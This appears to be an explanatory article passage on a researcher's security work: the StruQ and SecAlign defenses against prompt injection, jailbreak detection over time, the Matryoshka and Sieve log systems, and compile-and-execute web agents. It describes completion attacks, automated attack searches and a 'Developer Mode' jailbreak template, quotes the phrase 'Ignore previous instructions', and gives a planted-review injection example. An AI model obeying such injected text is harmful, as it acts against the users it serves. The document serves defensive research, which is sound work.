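In StruQ, the application passes its instruction and its data as two separate inputs. This kind of separation is much older than language models. Telephone networks once carried control signals, including a 2,600-hertz tone, on the same line as callers' voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people could blow it into the phone to make free calls. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Similarly, text typed into a form could act as a database command, and the remedy was again to send commands and data separately.

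In StruQ, a program called the front end combines the instruction and the data in a fixed format that marks where each begins. Ordinary formats use plain text for these markers, such as hash signs followed by the word "instruction," which an attacker can also type. StruQ uses reserved tokens that have no other purpose. The front end deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until none remain, since removing one marker can join the text on either side into another.

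This filter is meant to stop completion attacks. For example, if an application uses a model to check whether an email is a sales pitch, the attacker can end the email with a fake answer, "yes," followed by a copy of the marker that opens an instruction, and then a new order. The model's input then looks like a finished task followed by a second one.

The markers work only if the model is trained to follow them, so the team also changed the training. They fine-tuned base models on a standard collection of instructions, data and correct answers. They left half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction, as in a completion attack. Examples without data stayed unchanged because they had nowhere to insert an injection. The correct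 answer was always the one for the genuine instruction.

The tests used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models from 2023, so the results cover that generation of models and attacks. The goal of most attacks, across 208 test cases, was to make the model print "Hacked!" The competition entries kept the contest's original instructions and targeted a different phrase.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
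|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Completion, exact markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Completion, near-copies of markers | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Competition entries | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all attacks written by hand. Simpler defenses did much worse against completion attacks on Llama. These attacks still succeeded 83% of the time when the prompt warned the model not to follow instructions in the data, and 39% of the time when the prompt repeated the real instruction after the data.

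The last two attacks in the table are automated searches. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, another language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response, making about 100 attempts. Many of the injections it found were tailored to the task. For example, when the genuine instruction was to run some code, it wrote the injected instruction as a line of code. StruQ's training had paired instructions with data at random, so it included few injections that fit the task this well. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of gibberish that pushes the model toward the attacker's answer. It needs access to the model's internal calculations and about 256,000 queries for each case, which few real attackers could manage, but it shows how vulnerable the models remained.

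StruQ had little effect on the models' usefulness. A GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 67.2% of the comparisons without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral fell from 80.0% to 78.7%, a drop at the edge of statistical significance. StruQ suits applications whose developers can label the instruction and the data, but not chatbots, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

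Several months after the first version of StruQ, researchers at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text the model retrieves with tools. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalization of StruQ's two channels. OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini.

### What came after StruQ

Chen and Wagner continued the work with researchers at Meta, without Piet. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced StruQ's weakness to its training goal. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this barely reduces the chance of any particular wrong one.

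SecAlign trains a model on both desired and undesired responses to prompts that contain an injection. If the task is to write a program that tests for prime numbers and the injected question is whether dinosaurs exist, the model learns to prefer the program to the reply "No, dinosaurs are extinct." On two newer models, versions of Mistral and Llama 3, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, compared with 1% and 8% against SecAlign.

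In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to larger models and to agents, which are language models that take actions with tools, and found that it could stop them from completing their tasks. On one set of agent tasks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% without a defense and only 6.2% with SecAlign. The training had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user.

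Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. With these changes, the Llama model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks in that test succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without a defense. Only this model completed more tasks with the defense than without it, while the completion rates of three others fell by one or two percentage points. In a separate test, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack still succeeded 47% of the time against the defended Llama model, and Chen and colleagues wrote that prompt injection "is not solved."

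In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored stronger attacks to 12 published defenses, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Sitawarin, by then at Google DeepMind, was a main contributor to that study. In 2026 Sitawarin again worked with Chen and Wagner, this time on SecPO, a training method meant to withstand such attacks.

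## Agents, security logs and the 2026 dissertation

A defense can also weaken without anyone targeting it, because users keep finding new attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The detector is a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests before a chatbot answers them. Most of the jailbreaks in the study are reusable templates. One popular template told ChatGPT to act as if in a "Developer Mode," and users added their own harmful question. When AI companies train their models to refuse familiar templates, users turn to new ones, which look less and less like the detector's training examples.

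Piet and colleagues kept the detector current by retraining it every week on its own decisions. The existing detector labels the week's prompts, and the training program adds them to the earlier data and produces a new detector, without anyone checking the labels. The method relies on templates changing slowly. If this week's are similar enough to last week's for the detector to recognize them, they become training examples that help it recognize next week's.

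When set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector trained only once missed 4.2% of jailbreaks, and the one retrained on its own labels missed 0.3%. Retraining with the correct label for every prompt did no better, so human labeling after the first month would have added nothing. But when the team started with only one week of labeled prompts and set the detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the one retrained on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by the one trained only once.

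The test data consist of 19,650 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations and about 3,900 jailbreaks. Roughly 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The team simulated the other 3,000 using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. For each day, a program drew ten templates from a pool of 76, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and added a different harmful question to each, so the same templates recur many times. The team estimated daily votes by drawing straight lines between snapshots of the site, which makes the templates' popularity change smoothly. Self-training needs gradual change, so it may perform worse on a real service's traffic. The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to mislead it.

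The team built a second system to catch jailbreaks unlike any earlier ones by testing what a prompt does. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected template from the question inside it. The system then puts ten other questions into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the template produces harmful answers of at least five types, the system counts it as a jailbreak. The system caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which made it less accurate than the retrained detector. But on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful ones, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

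### Parsers for security logs

A security team investigating a break-in has to combine logs from many programs, each with its own format. After the date and time, one line from a computer joining a network is:

`nfs1 dhclient[1226]: bound to 10.70.37.157 -- renewal in 40434 seconds.`

When the program dhclient obtains the network address 10.70.37.157, it logs the address with the words "bound to". A similar program might write "IP=10.70.37.157" instead, so an analyst who searched for "bound to" would miss that entry. Security teams handle such differences by writing parsers, programs that turn each log line into named fields. Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* that they once needed a 160-line program, with a search pattern of 3,616 characters, just to extract successful SSH logins.

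Real systems produce millions of log lines a day, so having a language model read them all directly is impractical. An attacker who can get text into a log could also use prompt injection to hide an intrusion from the model. The team's system, Matryoshka, uses a model only to write the parser. The model first describes each line in words, and Matryoshka groups lines with similar descriptions. This works better than comparing the raw lines, which are full of addresses and numbers. For each group, the model then works out which parts of the lines vary and writes a precise pattern for each part. In the example, the patterns pick out the computer's name, the process number 1226, the address and the number of seconds.

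Next, the model names the variable parts. A search for "source_ip" would miss lines where the same field is called "src_ip," so Matryoshka shows the model the names it has already given to similar fields. A final step matches these names to OCSF, a standard vocabulary for security data with tens of thousands of entries. Ordinary pattern matching then handles new lines without the model, so instructions hidden in them can't influence it. Malicious text in the logs used to build the parser could still affect the parser.

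The team tested Matryoshka on about 660,000 lines from five kinds of log, which users had attached to public Red Hat bug reports. In up to ten typical searches per log, an average of 96% of the lines returned were correct, and the searches found 95% of the lines they should have. When the team searched for a single phrase instead, the figures were 94% and 80%, though the researchers acknowledge that a real analyst would probably try harder. They created the correct answers used for scoring by checking and fixing Matryoshka's own output, which may favor it.

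With the standard OCSF names, the figures fell to 66% and 69%, because one wrong match can make a common field impossible to search. Building a parser took 26 minutes to 19 hours, depending on the log. The system as tested cannot learn formats that first appear after the parser is built.

### Sieve: a new program for each question

Hours of preparation are a problem during an investigation. Luo, Piet and Wagner's system, Sieve, described in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), does without a parser. An analyst asks a question in plain English, such as which users logged in from two different addresses within 60 seconds. Ordinary software collects an example of each type of line in the log, which takes about a minute at most. A language model then uses the question and the examples to write a short program that searches the whole log for the answer. If the program fails, the model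 receives the error message and can try again up to four times.

Luo and colleagues wrote 133 questions about the same five logs. For the 53 harder ones, which involve counting, timing or linking several lines, they compared Sieve with scripts they wrote by hand. Sieve's average error was 0.10 and the scripts' was 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong and missing results. On simple questions, the two did about equally well. The scripts represent what an analyst might write in less than ten minutes, so an expert with more time would narrow the gap.

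Matryoshka's slower analysis of the log formats raised Sieve's overall score only from 0.939 to 0.947, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Luo and colleagues suggest using Matryoshka's parsers for detection rules that run all the time and Sieve for one-off questions.

Unlike a finished Matryoshka parser, Sieve exposes a model to raw log lines during an investigation, including any that an attacker wrote. Sieve limits the damage that the model's program can do by running it without network access and restricting which files it can change. An instruction hidden in the logs could still lead the model to write a program that leaves out the attacker's activity.

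### Web agents that plan before they read

In both log systems, a language model writes a program and ordinary software runs it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, should work this way by default.

Most web agents follow a design called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting." The agent reads the current page, uses a model to choose the next action, takes that action, and repeats. Suppose a user asks an agent to add the best-rated noise-canceling headphones under $200 to their shopping cart. The agent searches the shop and opens products one by one to read their reviews. An attacker has posted a review of a $2,000 pair that tells AI models to ignore the budget and buy that pair. The model reads this review while choosing the next action, and the agent is logged in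 to the user's account. The model might follow the instruction, and another attacker could tell it to export the user's private data.

A compile-and-execute agent writes its entire program before it looks at the shop's products or reviews. The program searches for noise-canceling headphones, keeps those under $200, sorts them by rating and adds the first one to the cart. The malicious review has no effect because no model reads it, and the price check is an ordinary comparison of numbers.

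Some tasks, such as summarizing reviews, need a model to interpret text. For these, the program can call a model that has no tools and can return only a specified kind of value, such as a summary or a yes or no. A malicious review might distort the summary, but it cannot add a purchase that the program does not contain.

Piet and colleagues' design prevents what they call control-flow hijacking, in which outside text gives the agent new actions. It does not prevent outcome manipulation, in which the text changes the result of actions already in the program. This can still be serious. For example, if a program approves a software change whenever a model judges the code valid, an attacker who fools the model can get bad code approved.

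### The interfaces such agents need

An agent can plan this way only if it knows in advance what each action does. A click has no fixed effect, since clicking the same spot may open a product on one page and submit an order on another. Piet and colleagues therefore want websites to provide typed, task-level functions. A product search, for instance, would take a phrase and return a list in which every name is text and every price is a number. The function's documentation would state whether calling it changes anything on the site.

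Such functions do not stop prompt injection by themselves. A ReAct agent could use one function to fetch reviews, then follow an instruction in one of them and use another function to buy something. Fixing the program in advance prevents this.

Many websites offer no such interface or only part of one. Developers can fill the gaps with scripts that operate the site through a browser, but these may break when the layout changes. If a language model explores the live site to write the scripts, malicious text there could corrupt them and affect every later program that uses them. Piet and colleagues say such scripts must be handwritten or validated before an agent relies on them.

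Six annotators reviewed 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites, to estimate how many would suit the design. They judged that a fixed program could do 81% of the tasks without a model at run time and the other 19% with a model to interpret text, and that no task would require a new plan partway through. These judgments assume complete interfaces, and no agent attempted the tasks. The existing interface for WebArena's discussion forum supports only a third of the tasks there.

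### When the next step depends on the page

WebArena's tasks state what the user wants, but people also make requests such as "read my emails and complete all the action items." The next action then depends on instructions in an email, so the agent cannot write it into a program beforehand. An agent that follows such instructions is also vulnerable to anyone who can email the user. Piet and colleagues accept that their design does not support these tasks.

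A program can respond to what it finds on a page if the possibilities are known in advance, for example by choosing the next pair of headphones when the first is out of stock. Unexpected results are harder to handle. In one of the paper's examples, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker." A ReAct agent would try a shorter phrase, while a fixed program would stop unless its code included a second search.

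Piet and colleagues propose several responses to such failures. The agent could report the problem to the user, or write a new program using an error code that contains no text from the site. With the user's permission, it could switch to ReAct with restricted powers. They consider ReAct the better choice for sites that change often, open-ended exploration, and tasks that span many sites.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends complete plans for structured sites such as shops and step-by-step decisions for sites whose contents keep changing. It places GitLab, a site for managing software projects, in the second group. The WebArena annotators, however, judged that fixed programs could do 91% of GitLab tasks without a model. They assumed an interface that hides the changing page from the agent, which may explain part of the difference.

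### Baya, a working version

In November 2026, Chow, Zhu and colleagues, with Piet as last author, tested the proposal in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, using an agent named Baya. The team built interfaces by hand for four WebArena sites. When a program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, using only error messages that exclude the site's content. The comparison agents used ReAct with either a browser alone or a browser and the same functions as Baya.

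| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| ReAct with browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| ReAct with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

The completion rates are averages across three models on 581 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya led the ReAct agent with functions by 22.9 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya was only 2.4 points ahead of the better ReAct agent, and it did worse than the agent with functions on the shop and its administration site. Some jobs are easier in a browser. For example, a shopper can reorder an item by clicking one button, while Baya has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, supply the shipping and billing details, and submit the order.

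The attack figures come from a separate test with 84 cases and count any step toward the attacker's goal. Attacks rarely achieved that goal, even against the ReAct agents; the rate was 5.6% for one combination of agent, model and site and zero for all others. On the forum with Claude, the ReAct agent with functions also resisted every attack, and it completed 91.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 61.1% for Baya. Baya's advantage is that it does not rely on a model to recognize attacks, though its protection requires correctly built functions and error messages that never repeat text from other users.

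Only 11 of Baya's 627 programs (1.8%) exposed a model to website content by calling one while running. The annotators had expected a far larger share. Many of the other programs used approximate text matching instead. Baya is slow because it writes and tests a program for each task, though reusing programs for common tasks could reduce the average time and cost. The figures in the table leave out the work of building and maintaining the interfaces.

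Agents with long-term memory keep information between sessions, and that information also needs protection. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) provides a way to compare defenses for these agents.

### The dissertation and the move to Google

Piet's dissertation, *AI-Assisted Signal Extraction and Misuse Detection in Internet Systems*, combines his network research with his work on language models. Its abstract divides security analysis into observability, which means obtaining useful signals, and detection, which means using those signals to identify activity. Matryoshka and GGFAST fall under observability, and the SSH impostor detector falls under detection.

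The dissertation then extends this scheme to language models. Watermarking serves observability because a watermark signals where a text came from. The work on jailbreaks that change over time is a form of detection. Defenses against prompt injection fit the scheme less well, since methods such as Jatmo and StruQ make an application resist an attack without necessarily detecting it. The abstract does not mention the Ethereum research, Sieve or web agents.

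Piet had joined Google by June 2026. The Baya paper still lists Piet under UC Berkeley in November, perhaps because the research began there.
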